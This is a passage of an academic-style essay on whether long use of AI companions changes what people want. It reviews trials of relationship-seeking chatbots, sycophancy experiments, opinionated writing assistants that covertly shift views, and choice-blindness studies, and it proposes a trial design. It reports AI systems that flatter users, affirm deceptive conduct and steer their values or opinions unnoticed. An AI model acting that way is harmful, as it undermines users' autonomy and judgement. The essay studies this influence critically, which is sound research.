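Pettigrew's proposal avoids that extreme, but its recommendation depends on the weights. Suppose a designer has both Bobs score every step. With equal weights, showing him conspiracy theories averages 0 a step and doing nothing averages −45, so the proposal favors influencing him. It favors doing nothing only if the believer's scores get less than about 35% of the weight. A designer who wants to protect Bob therefore has to justify counting the believer for less, and can't do so from the scores alone.

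Developers could instead write down values of their own for an assistant to follow. When Tomašev and colleagues added such values to their model, the values pulled everyone towards a common centre and made sub-cultures less distinct, even when people had little influence on one another. Written values are therefore another source of influence. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that principles that vary with context might weaken this effect. A written rule can still settle a case that training leaves vague. For instance, a developer could require an assistant to remind Alice of her first request once, then order the food if she still wants it.

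### Which Nora to serve

Nora's preferences changed over four years, so her companion could have served the preferences she had at any point in that time. If its developer had rewarded it for her approval at each moment, it would have earned more reward as she grew fonder of it, which would have favoured making her fonder. Using her approval at the end would have been no safer, because she would have judged the companion by preferences that had already shifted towards it.

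Serving the preferences Nora had when she started using the app would have protected her wish for friends in variant B, where plenty of possible friends lived nearby. In variant C, it would have undermined her later decision to want friends less, because she still longed for them on her first day. The result depends on whether the developer recorded her preferences before or after she made that decision, which seems arbitrary.

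The inaction baseline works worst in variant A. In a remote town, with night shifts and nobody to befriend, Nora's wish for friends might have faded without any app, as Elster described. A companion that helped her find other night workers to have breakfast with might have kept the wish alive. A strict limit on influence would forbid that help to protect an adjustment she never chose.

Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help friends whose wishes are changing, even without a theory of how to do it. After a few months, a friend in the companion's position might mention that Nora hadn't talked about her old colleague for a while, and ask whether she wanted to ring her. The Nora who wanted friends would be grateful, and the contented Nora could say no. ParetoUD would rule out the question if the contented Nora minded it even slightly and gained nothing from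 it. This is too strict, because the question would take her a few seconds and might be her last easy chance to notice what she was giving up.

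## Whether long AI use changes what people want

The fall in Nora's wish for company from 80 to 30 was made up for the example. Finding out whether anything similar happens to real people takes experiments and surveys, and most of the useful ones date from 2025 and 2026.

### What would count as evidence

To find out whether an AI changed what people want, researchers have to measure people's preferences before and after use. Hours of use are a poor substitute because they can rise for other reasons, such as a friend moving away.

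Researchers also need a comparison group. Suppose 500 people start using an AI companion in September and go out less by December. The cold weather could explain that. If the researchers had picked those 500 at random from 1,000 volunteers, a clear difference between the two halves would be good evidence that the companion caused it. What the other half does instead also matters. A trial that compares a warm chatbot with a cold one can show the effect of warmth, but not how people would have turned out without a chatbot.

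The study must also last long enough, since a change of heart that is gone by lunchtime isn't a changed preference.

Many published findings are about changes in people's beliefs or attachments rather than in what they want from life. For example, people may come to think that an AI has feelings, or they may want more of the AI without wanting friends any less. Few researchers have measured changes in values, such as caring more about success, which come closest to the deeper preferences that the argument about ownership concerns.

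### A month with a chatbot that seeks a relationship

The best evidence on attachment comes from two trials that Hannah Rose Kirk, Henry Davidson and colleagues describe in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (December 2025). They trained a *steering vector*, a pattern of numbers added to the internal activity of a language model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. Adding it made the model joke, express emotions, claim to have lived through things and show interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They made five versions by varying the strength from −1 to +1, including the unaltered model at zero.

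In the main trial, the researchers randomly assigned a representative sample of 2,028 UK adults to these versions. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. The researchers also randomized whether each person would discuss emotional and personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model could draw on earlier chats. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

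The table shows the differences in the main trial between people who used relationship-seeking versions and people who used relationship-avoiding ones. All scales run from 0 to 100.

| What people reported | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| The AI was engaging | +7.4 |
| The AI was likeable | +5.4 |
| The AI was helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
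| Relying on the AI | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal information | +2.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Psychologists distinguish *liking* something, which is the pleasure it gives, from *wanting* it, which is the drive to seek it again. The two don't always go together. Some smokers, for example, no longer enjoy cigarettes but still crave them. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues found signs of this. In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings fell for the relationship-seeking versions and rose for the others at about the same rate.

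Over the same weeks, sadness at the end of conversations rose by 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with versions of the model that sought a relationship more strongly. Participants' sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week. However, most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model. Some of it may have been ordinary regret at a routine ending.

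The question about future AI companionship measures a want most directly. The researchers also asked it before the trial, and the 5.8-point difference adjusts for those earlier answers. They found no significant difference a month after a single conversation, which suggests that repeated contact matters. But the 5.8 points are the difference between people who had a warm model and people who had a cold one, and part of that gap may be because the cold models put people off. People who had talked to a model for a month reported more interest in AI companionship than people who had talked to one once, which points to a real increase. That comparison is weaker because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two trials.

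The study also measured attachment through behavior. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their model, and 44% did so. The odds of doing so were about twice as high after a month of use as after one conversation. Overall, participants said goodbye to relationship-seeking versions no more often than to relationship-avoiding ones, because many also said goodbye to the coldest version.

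The researchers then sorted people by how each person's answers had changed. For 23%, wanting the AI rose while liking it fell, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependence. About 68% of participants wanted the AI more over time and about 41% liked it less, so if the two trends were unrelated, about 28% would have shown both. The actual share was lower, which means that liking and wanting still tended to move together.

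The random assignment gives better evidence that they can separate. For every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking version of the AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one extra person showed the pattern. That result is borderline and would only just pass a stricter statistical test. The evidence is firmer for people who had both a relationship-seeking version and emotional conversations, with about one extra case for every 11 people.

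Four weeks with a relationship-seeking model had no detectable effect on people's emotional health, loneliness or social ties. The model raised their mood by 2.5 points just after a conversation, but this benefit faded over the month. Giving the model access to earlier chats made little difference to liking or attachment, even though participants clearly noticed it. Memory may therefore matter less than the first section's account of long relationships suggests, at least within a month.

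### A month with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person both a format (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or the person's own choice).

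After the four weeks, participants were slightly less lonely on average and socialised slightly less with other people. Fang and colleagues point out that every group in the trial used a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialised less. After adjustment for starting levels, the regression coefficients for daily time were 0.03 for loneliness, 0.10 for dependence and −0.05 for socialising. But participants chose how long to talk, and adjusting for starting levels doesn't account for events during the month. For example, a man whose girlfriend leaves him in the second week will probably be lonelier by the fourth and may also talk to ChatGPT more, which would add to the association even if the chatbot had done him no harm.

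An older survey of companion-app users, *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), had the same problem. People who used the apps more had smaller social networks, but because the study surveyed people only once, it couldn't show whether heavy use had shrunk their networks (roughly variant B of Nora's case) or people with few friends had turned to the apps (roughly variant A).

The randomized parts of the ChatGPT trial gave less worrying results. People using either voice were less emotionally dependent than people using text, with coefficients of −0.07 for the neutral voice and −0.11 for the expressive one. This seems to conflict with the finding that relationship-seeking models increase attachment. However, the coefficients compare people who used the chatbot for equal amounts of time, and the expressive voice led people to use it for longer, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 with text. If a friendly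 voice makes people more dependent by keeping them talking, the coefficients leave out that effect.

The trials also seem to disagree about personal conversation. In the ChatGPT trial, Fang and colleagues found that personal conversation was associated with less dependence than conversation on topics people chose themselves. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues found that emotional conversation raised reliance on the AI by 8.6 points compared with talking about policy. These results may not conflict, because people who chose their own topics in the ChatGPT trial could have chosen personal ones.

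Most participants didn't develop much desire to use ChatGPT. They used it for 5.3 minutes a day on average, barely more than the study required, and this hardly changed over the four weeks. They were also paid $100, according to OpenAI's companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), so they had a reason to continue even if they didn't want to. After the first week, the average score for emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers had no earlier measurement, so they would have missed any attachment that formed in the first few days.

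### Changes in belief

After a month with a relationship-seeking model, people were more inclined to say that AI seems conscious (by 11 points) and that it really is conscious (by 4.9 points). A single conversation had no detectable effect on the belief that AI really is conscious. People also placed their model 14.5 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, but on average still regarded it as more of a tool.

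Such beliefs can give people reasons to want things. If Nora thought her companion felt lonely without her, she would have a reason to spend the evening with it. The researchers didn't test whether participants who wanted more AI companionship did so because of what they had come to believe. If so, some of the change in what they wanted reflected a change in their factual beliefs.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. In 0.048% of them (about one in 2,000), users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, such as a conspiracy theory, and often to have acted on it. Most of these users still held the belief when the conversation ended. There was no comparison group, so it is unknown how many would have come to believe the same thing anyway.

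### Changes in values

The same study is the largest search for distorted value judgements. Sharma and colleagues say that a conversation has *value judgment distortion potential* when a user lets the AI make her moral judgements, so that its values might displace her own. In a typical case, a woman repeatedly asks whether her partner's behaviour is acceptable. Claude calls him toxic and tells her to leave, without asking what she wants from a relationship. Users nearly always asked for such verdicts and rarely argued with them.

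Sharma and McCain did this work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic reports that about one conversation in 2,100 had severe potential of this kind, and about one in 210 had moderate potential. The risk was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where about 8% had moderate or severe potential for distorting beliefs, values or actions. These rates are rough. When the researchers checked the classifying model against human ratings, over 95% of its ratings came within one level of the human one, but the scale had only four levels, so a moderate case rated as severe would still count as agreement.

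The main sample contained conversations with the potential to distort users' value judgements, but no detected case in which this had actually happened. This is only weakly reassuring, because the method could detect a case only if the user recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation. A woman who had fully adopted Claude's view of her partner would not have seen a problem to mention. The researchers also saw separate conversations and couldn't follow users from week to week, so they couldn't have observed a gradual change like Nora's.

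Experiments can show cause more directly. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than other people did, even when users described deception or illegal conduct. In three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict with someone else. One possible reason, according to the 2025 preprint of the same title, is that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often than the non-sycophantic replies did.

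It isn't clear that these people's values had changed. Someone who becomes convinced that she was in the right has less reason to apologise, even if she cares about her friend as much as before. She could be mistaken about the quarrel, and become willing to apologise once a third person explained what she had done. But the experiments do show that one conversation with an AI that agrees with her can change how a person intends to treat someone she knows. If an AI agrees with her after every quarrel, she may lose friends without ever deciding to end the friendships.

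Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured values themselves. They asked 200 American adults to write advice about real dilemmas, such as whether a man should take a better job in another city when his partner wants to stay. After each dilemma, participants rated from 1 to 6 how much they valued things like achievement, freedom, tradition and concern for others. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers had told not to recommend anything or argue for any value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

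The people who had talked to a chatbot shifted from social goals towards personal ones more than the readers did. The difference was 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini, which are small to medium effects. Most of the change came from valuing personal success more, and concern for others hardly fell in absolute terms. Nobody had asked the chatbots to encourage this shift, and how much participants liked or trusted them didn't predict who shifted.

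By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference between the chatbot groups and the readers was close to zero. Part of the gap closed because the readers drifted towards personal goals by 0.11 points, while the chatbot groups fell back by 0.20 to 0.27. The conversations also took several minutes longer than reading, so the design can't separate the effect of talking to an AI from the effect of thinking about the problem for longer. A shift that mostly disappears within one short task is too brief to be a changed preference.

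*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports effects that lasted two weeks, but the study used a chatbot built to persuade. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. They discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and had neutral conversations paired with four others. The chatbot argued for leniency when a participant's rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below.

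When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 two weeks later among the 47 people who returned. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, though this comparison included only 26 people. The neutral conversations produced no significant change.

The result is harder to interpret because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to move that way when people rate something a second time, even if no one has tried to persuade them. The neutral acts don't rule this out, because their average rating was already near the middle. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses excluded this explanation. Despite the paper's title, they measured judgements about particular acts. A student might decide that favouring a relative isn't so bad without valuing fairness any less in general.

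A companion like Nora's falls between these two experiments. Nobody has told it to persuade her of anything, but it may lean the same way every evening for years. Neither experiment included repeated conversations like these.

### What ratings from single conversations reward

These studies suggest that training on ratings from single conversations can unintentionally give AI systems habits that leave users worse off in some way. In Kirk, Davidson and colleagues' trial, a developer who relied on first conversations would have seen an 11-point advantage in engagement and trained the model to be warmer. Over weeks of use, people would then have found that model less engaging but become sadder to leave it.

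This mechanism is simpler than the incentives to influence people that Carroll and colleagues formalize, in which a system gains by changing the person who will judge it. Here the problem can arise without any change in the raters, because they can give sincere ratings too early.

Other studies support the first step. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people trusted the sycophantic AI more, rated its answers more highly and were more likely to say they would return. Sharma and colleagues analysed over 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorting beliefs, values or actions received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share fell below average where users showed signs of having made a value judgement or taken an action that wasn't really theirs. This drop is partly built into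 the method, since the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret, so it is limited evidence that harm appears later.

A more direct test found no such push. Sharma and colleagues took a standard *preference model*, which predicts which replies people will prefer and supplies the reward during training. They gave Claude 360 prompts designed to elicit replies that take over users' judgements, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model's scores to choose among them. The share of replies that took over the user's judgement changed little. The preference model had been trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so it may have avoided a bias that raw thumbs-up ratings would have introduced, but it also did little to screen out such replies.

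A developer who waited a month to collect the ratings would still have chosen a warm model, because by the twentieth conversation people still found the relationship-seeking versions 4 points more engaging. If the gap had kept closing at the same rate, it would have disappeared after about 11 more conversations. But engagement ratings wouldn't reveal growing attachment, however late a developer collected them, so the developer would have to ask about attachment separately.

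AI models have become more relationship-seeking, as the mechanism predicts. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found a rise of 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model behaved like their version of Llama with relationship-seeking set to about 0.3. Attachment in their trial peaked at 0.5 and was lower at the maximum of 1, which many people found off-putting. The trend alone doesn't show whether the mechanism caused the rise or companies made their models friendlier on purpose.

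### From weeks to years

None of these trials lasted longer than four weeks, and Nora used her companion for four years. We can't estimate the effect over four years by multiplying the four-week result, because a difference of 5.8 points every four weeks would add up to about 300 points on a scale that stops at 100. The effect must level off at some point, perhaps after five weeks or after two years. Some changes level off very early. For example, participants' sense of whether their model was a tool or a friend had settled by the end of the first week.

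Small effects that seem to fade may also add up. Suppose a conversation shifts someone's values by 0.4 points on a six-point scale, and 99% of the shift is gone by the next day. The remaining 0.004 points would be far too small for a study of 200 people to detect. But if these remainders simply accumulated, they would total 4 points after 1,000 conversations, most of the distance from one end of the scale to the other. Rahman and colleagues' results are compatible with this, but also with each shift disappearing completely, in which case 1,000 conversations would have no lasting effect.

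Trials also differ from ordinary life in who keeps going. Researchers ask all participants to continue, including those who get bored within days and would otherwise have deleted the app. People who use a companion for years have chosen to stay. They may be unusually easy to influence, or they may have preferred this kind of company from the start, which would leave less for the companion to change. We can't tell which from the average results of paid participants who talked for a few minutes a day.

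The trials show that, within a month, a chatbot's design can affect how much people want AI companionship, and that people find a warm chatbot more engaging at first than they do later. They don't show that years of use make people want friends less. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues asked about interest in AI companionship, and Fang and colleagues asked how much people socialised. But someone could become keener on AI while wanting friends as much as ever, or see her friends less while missing them more. The lack of harm to well-being after four weeks also doesn't show that years of use would be harmless.

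Even a four-year trial wouldn't show whether the companion had changed what Nora herself wanted. Suppose it found that for every 11 people with a relationship-seeking companion, one extra person came to prefer it to friends. Some users might have developed that preference anyway, and the result wouldn't identify whose preference the companion had changed. To judge that for Nora, someone would still have to look at her own history, including what she wanted before she downloaded the app.

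## Whether shifted preferences survive disclosure and time away

One way to examine Nora's history would be to tell her how her preference formed, take the companion away for two months, and then ask her again what she wants. The views of ownership differ on what her answer would show.

Suppose she learns that the developer trained the companion on ratings that favoured longer use, and she stops wanting it. Christman's later test is whether a person would feel alienated from a preference if she knew its history, so telling her comes close to actually running that test. Elster would be more interested in the two months away, because he expected an adaptive preference to reverse once the missing options came back.

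Suppose she keeps the preference and explains that the companion is patient and she sleeps better. On the growth view, she may by now have good reasons of her own. A critic of Frankfurt would answer that people can find reasons for almost anything they already want, so her explanation proves little.

Whether a preference fades or persists after time away, the result could mislead. A man who stops running for two months may lose his taste for it, even though the taste was entirely his own. Nora might still prefer the companion after a break only because her friends stopped calling long ago and removing the app doesn't bring them back.

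### Writing with an opinionated assistant

The most direct evidence on disclosure comes from experiments with AI writing assistants. These experiments measured opinions on public issues. Such opinions mix factual beliefs with values, so they are only a rough guide to lasting preferences.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, which the researchers had secretly prompted to argue for one side. People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided writers to argue for that side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided writers.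 The shifts in opinion were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction.

Few people noticed the slant. Only 30% said the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced when it contradicted their view, and only 10% did when it agreed with them.

The researchers didn't ask for people's opinions beforehand, because stating an opinion might have committed them to it. Instead, they asked participants at the end what they had thought before the task, and these recollections also differed according to which assistant a person had used. Someone who misremembers her earlier opinion has no reason to think it has changed.

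Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues ran two follow-up experiments, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Those with an assistant that favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. About 30% of them accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, which had less effect, so the arguments alone don't explain the shift.

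In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, while the comparison group's opinions did not change. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither disclosure reduced the shift, which surprised Williams-Ceci because similar warnings have worked against misinformation.

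This doesn't show that people learned how their opinions had formed and accepted it. The warnings described the assistant, and most participants denied that it had influenced them, so they would have seen nothing to correct. To run Christman's test, the researchers would have had to show each person her old answer beside her new one, explain what had probably caused the difference, and ask whether she stood by the new one. The influence may still have been covert in Colburn's sense, because people who deny an influence are not aware of it.

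Warnings do help with some tasks. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had people pretend to be doctors and classify tissue samples as diseased or healthy by whether they had more dark or light cells. An AI that always erred in the same direction helped them with 60 samples, and they then classified 25 alone. People who had read a warning about AI errors were less likely to pick up the bias. The protection was partial, since people with AI help still made more errors than people who had worked unaided throughout.

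A likely reason for the difference is that these participants could check the AI's advice by looking at the cells. There is no similar way to check an opinion on the death penalty or a preference for one sort of company over another. After a warning, Nora could reassess her preference, but only by the standards she has now.

### Defending choices one never made

Psychologists at Lund University have used conjuring tricks to study how people explain their preferences. In *choice blindness*, a person fails to notice that someone has swapped her choice for the option she rejected, and she often explains why she chose the rejected option.

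In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 40 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For six of the pairs, participants explained their choice while holding a photograph. In three of these, the experimenter had used a hidden card to hand them the photograph they had not chosen. Participants noticed no more than a third of the swaps, even counting those they mentioned only at the end.

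Later in the session, participants chose again from the same pairs of faces. They picked the same face as before 93% of the time when there had been no swap, but only 44% of the time after a swap they had missed, so in those cases they more often chose the face they had originally rejected.

People stuck to their first choice 82.5% of the time after swaps they had noticed. Knowing about the trick may protect a preference, or people may have noticed the swaps mainly where they had liked one face much better and would have chosen it again anyway.

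Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tried a similar trick with political opinions. In two experiments, 140 and 232 participants marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 proposals, such as returning control of schools from local councils to the state. The tablet then moved two of their answers to the opposite side of the scale. When participants went over their answers with an experimenter, they accepted about half of the false ones as their own.

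They rated the same proposals again a few minutes later and after a week. The table gives the share of ratings that had moved to the opposite side of the scale from the person's original answer.

| | After a few minutes | After a week |
|---|---|---|
| False answers that people accepted, first experiment | 73% | 41% |
| False answers that people accepted, second experiment | 67% | 47% |
| Unaltered answers, first experiment | 11% | 12% |
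| Unaltered answers, second experiment | 13% | 17% |

Part of the shift therefore wore off within a week, but much of it remained. Other evidence on how long such changes last is mixed. Strandberg and colleagues cite an experiment with faces in which the change had disappeared after a week. But Tali Sharot and colleagues reported in 2012 that people led to believe they had chosen a holiday destination still rated it more highly two to three years later.

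Half of the participants in the political experiments had to give reasons for their answers, and the rest only confirmed them. When people accepted a false answer, giving reasons for it increased the later shift by about ten points on a 100-point scale. This difference had not changed significantly a week later.

So being able to give reasons for a preference is poor evidence that someone held it before being asked. Being asked may also strengthen the preference. If a friend asks Nora why she prefers the companion, and she thinks of several good answers, she may like it more afterward. This is consistent with the growth view, because people sometimes talk themselves into loves that are plainly their own. But in that case the conversation with her friend helped make the preference hers, and her answers are weak evidence about the four years before it.

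Critics doubt that people are as blind to the swaps as they seem. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* argues that many participants notice the false outcome, and that those who accept it may have had only a weak memory of what they chose. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found that people in Argentina were less confident about altered answers even when they hadn't reported the alteration. Their voting intentions didn't change, unlike those of the Swedish voters in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013). If people notice a swap but don't mention it, that could explain why someone politely defends a face she didn't choose, but it explains less well why people would still lean towards a false political answer on a paper survey a week later.

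Strong preferences are harder to replace. In experiments by Strandberg and colleagues, people were more likely to correct a false answer if their original answer was extreme and they had felt sure of it. Nora's wish for friends, which she had held since childhood, should therefore be harder to replace than a view about who runs the schools.

Preferences between chatbot replies seem to be among the weaker ones people hold. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to compare pairs of AI answers, as raters do when developers train chatbots, and then to justify their choices. In 200 cases the page displayed the rejected answer as the chosen one, and participants missed 91% of these swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that connected Lucifer's title of "morning star" with the planet Venus. When the page displayed the other answer, which called Lucifer himself a planet, the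 participant praised it as specific and accurate. The reasons people give for preferring a reply may therefore reveal little about what they want, even before an AI has had years to influence them.

Strandberg and colleagues found that part of the shift lasted for a week, but they revealed the trick only after the final ratings, so they could not tell whether the shift would have survived disclosure. The writing studies did test disclosure, but they measured opinions only in the short term.

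### What happens when access stops

The best-known experiment on time away concerns Facebook. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), the economists Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of American users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The users spent more time with family and friends and more time watching television alone, and they became slightly happier. Several weeks after they were free to return, they were using the Facebook app over a fifth less than the comparison group. They also wanted less money to give it up again.

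Some of their earlier use had evidently depended on habit, or on not knowing what life without Facebook was like. But most of their use came back, and the earlier preference could still have been their own even though their use fell, as with the man who stopped running. The experiment also left out the most attached users, because it included only people who would leave for about $100 or less. Facebook's feed in 2018 also didn't talk to its users as a companion does.

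Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment with long-term users of AI companions, but companies have sometimes changed or withdrawn the product. In February 2023, the companion app Replika removed erotic role play. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2024) found that users often felt their companion had become someone else, mourned the old one and valued the new one less. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, members of the Reddit forum that Lee and colleagues studied tried to rebuild their companions on other services.

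These reactions are good evidence of attachment, but they don't show whether the preference was the users' own, since people grieve for friends they were right to love and also miss cigarettes they wish they had never tried. Users who moved their companion to another service had no real break from it, so we can't tell whether a few months without it would have changed what they wanted.

### A trial that would separate the views

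A better trial would combine a long period of use with disclosure and a break. Suppose researchers recruit 1,200 adults who have never used an AI companion and who live near people they could befriend. They randomly assign 400 to a companion whose developer trained it to keep people using it longer, 400 to a companion without that training, and 400 to no companion. The trial then has five steps.

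1. On the first day, participants rate how much they want human company and how much they want an AI's. They also make choices with real costs, for instance between a voucher for dinner with a friend and three free months of an app. Then they record their meta-preferences: which changes in these wants they would accept, which they would resist, and whose word should count if they later change their minds.
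2. For a year, people in the two companion groups use the app as much as they like.
3. A random half of each companion group then goes without it for eight weeks, while the other half keeps it. The researchers offer everyone regular chances to meet people, so that those on a break have more than an empty evening to return to.
4. Half of the people on a break, and half of those who kept the app, then receive a full disclosure. It explains how the developer trained their companion, how far their own wants have moved since the first day, and how far wants moved among people with no companion. The others read something neutral about AI.
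5. Everyone rates their wants again, and once more six months later. They say whether they accept the change in themselves, and only then look at what they wrote on the first day.

The record from the first day is essential because people remember their earlier opinions as closer to their new ones. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, participants who had missed a swap later misreported their original answer 70% of the time, almost always in the direction of the swap, compared with 19% for unaltered answers. Writing down preferences could make them harder to change, an effect Jakesch and colleagues were trying to avoid, so a small extra group should skip the first questionnaire. Participants should explain their preferences only after the last rating, in case explaining strengthens them.

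If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, comparing two groups of 400 people would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. Testing disclosure within one companion group means comparing 200 people with 200, so the difference would have to be about 7 points to have the same chance of detection. The researchers would need to recruit more people to allow for dropouts.

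The trial would also be ethically awkward, because some participants would spend a year using a product that the researchers suspect weakens the desire for friends. The researchers would have to tell everyone about this risk at the start, which is already a mild form of disclosure, and they would have to stop the trial early if participants were losing friends.

### What each view would conclude

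The views differ on what it means when someone keeps a changed preference, but they don't predict how many people will. Three hypothetical participants used the companion trained for longer use. By the end of the year, each wants human company much less than before and approves of the change, though each wrote on the first day that they would resist a change that large.

Ines keeps her new preference through the break and after learning about the training, and she still approves of it. Omar keeps his through the break but rejects it when he learns about the training. Ruth loses hers during the break, once she is seeing people again and before she learns about the training. The table shows whether each person's preference at the end of the year was their own.

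| View | Ines | Omar | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present endorsement | Hers | His until he rejected it | Hers until it faded |
| Christman's 1991 test | Not hers | Not his | Not hers |
| Christman's later test | Hers, if nothing distorts her reflection | Not his, if he now feels alienated from it | Depends on how she would react to its history |
| Hidden adjustment | Hers, if the reasons she gives are the real ones | Not his, if his own explanation of it no longer holds | Not hers, if she had told herself that friends weren't worth having |
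| Westlund's account | Hers, if she can answer objections for herself | His, if he could have answered them | Hers, if she could have answered them |
| Growth | Hers, if she prefers the companion for benefits she can name | Not his, if small pressures to stay were what held him | Hers while it lasted, like any taste that fades |

The row for Christman's 1991 test uses the first-day answers as a guide to what each person would have resisted. The guide is imperfect because none of them had tried living with a companion at that point.

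Group results would help to interpret Omar's case. If disclosure led many people to reject their preference in the group whose companion was trained for longer use, but few in the other companion group, that would be good evidence that they objected to the training itself. If disclosure had the same effect in both groups, people might only have been upset to learn how much they had changed, or the researchers might have made the account too gloomy. The follow-up six months later would help to distinguish a passing shock from what Christman had in mind, a lasting wish to be rid of the preference.

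Ines's case would remain hard, because Frankfurt's view and the 1991 test lead to different conclusions about her even when all the facts are known. What she wrote about whose word should count may narrow the disagreement. If she wrote that she would trust her later self, she gave that self some authority to accept the change, though without knowing what that self would be like. If she wrote that she wanted someone to bring her back however happy she claimed to be, her present approval conflicts with an instruction she gave for this situation. She should read that instruction before deciding whether to ignore it.
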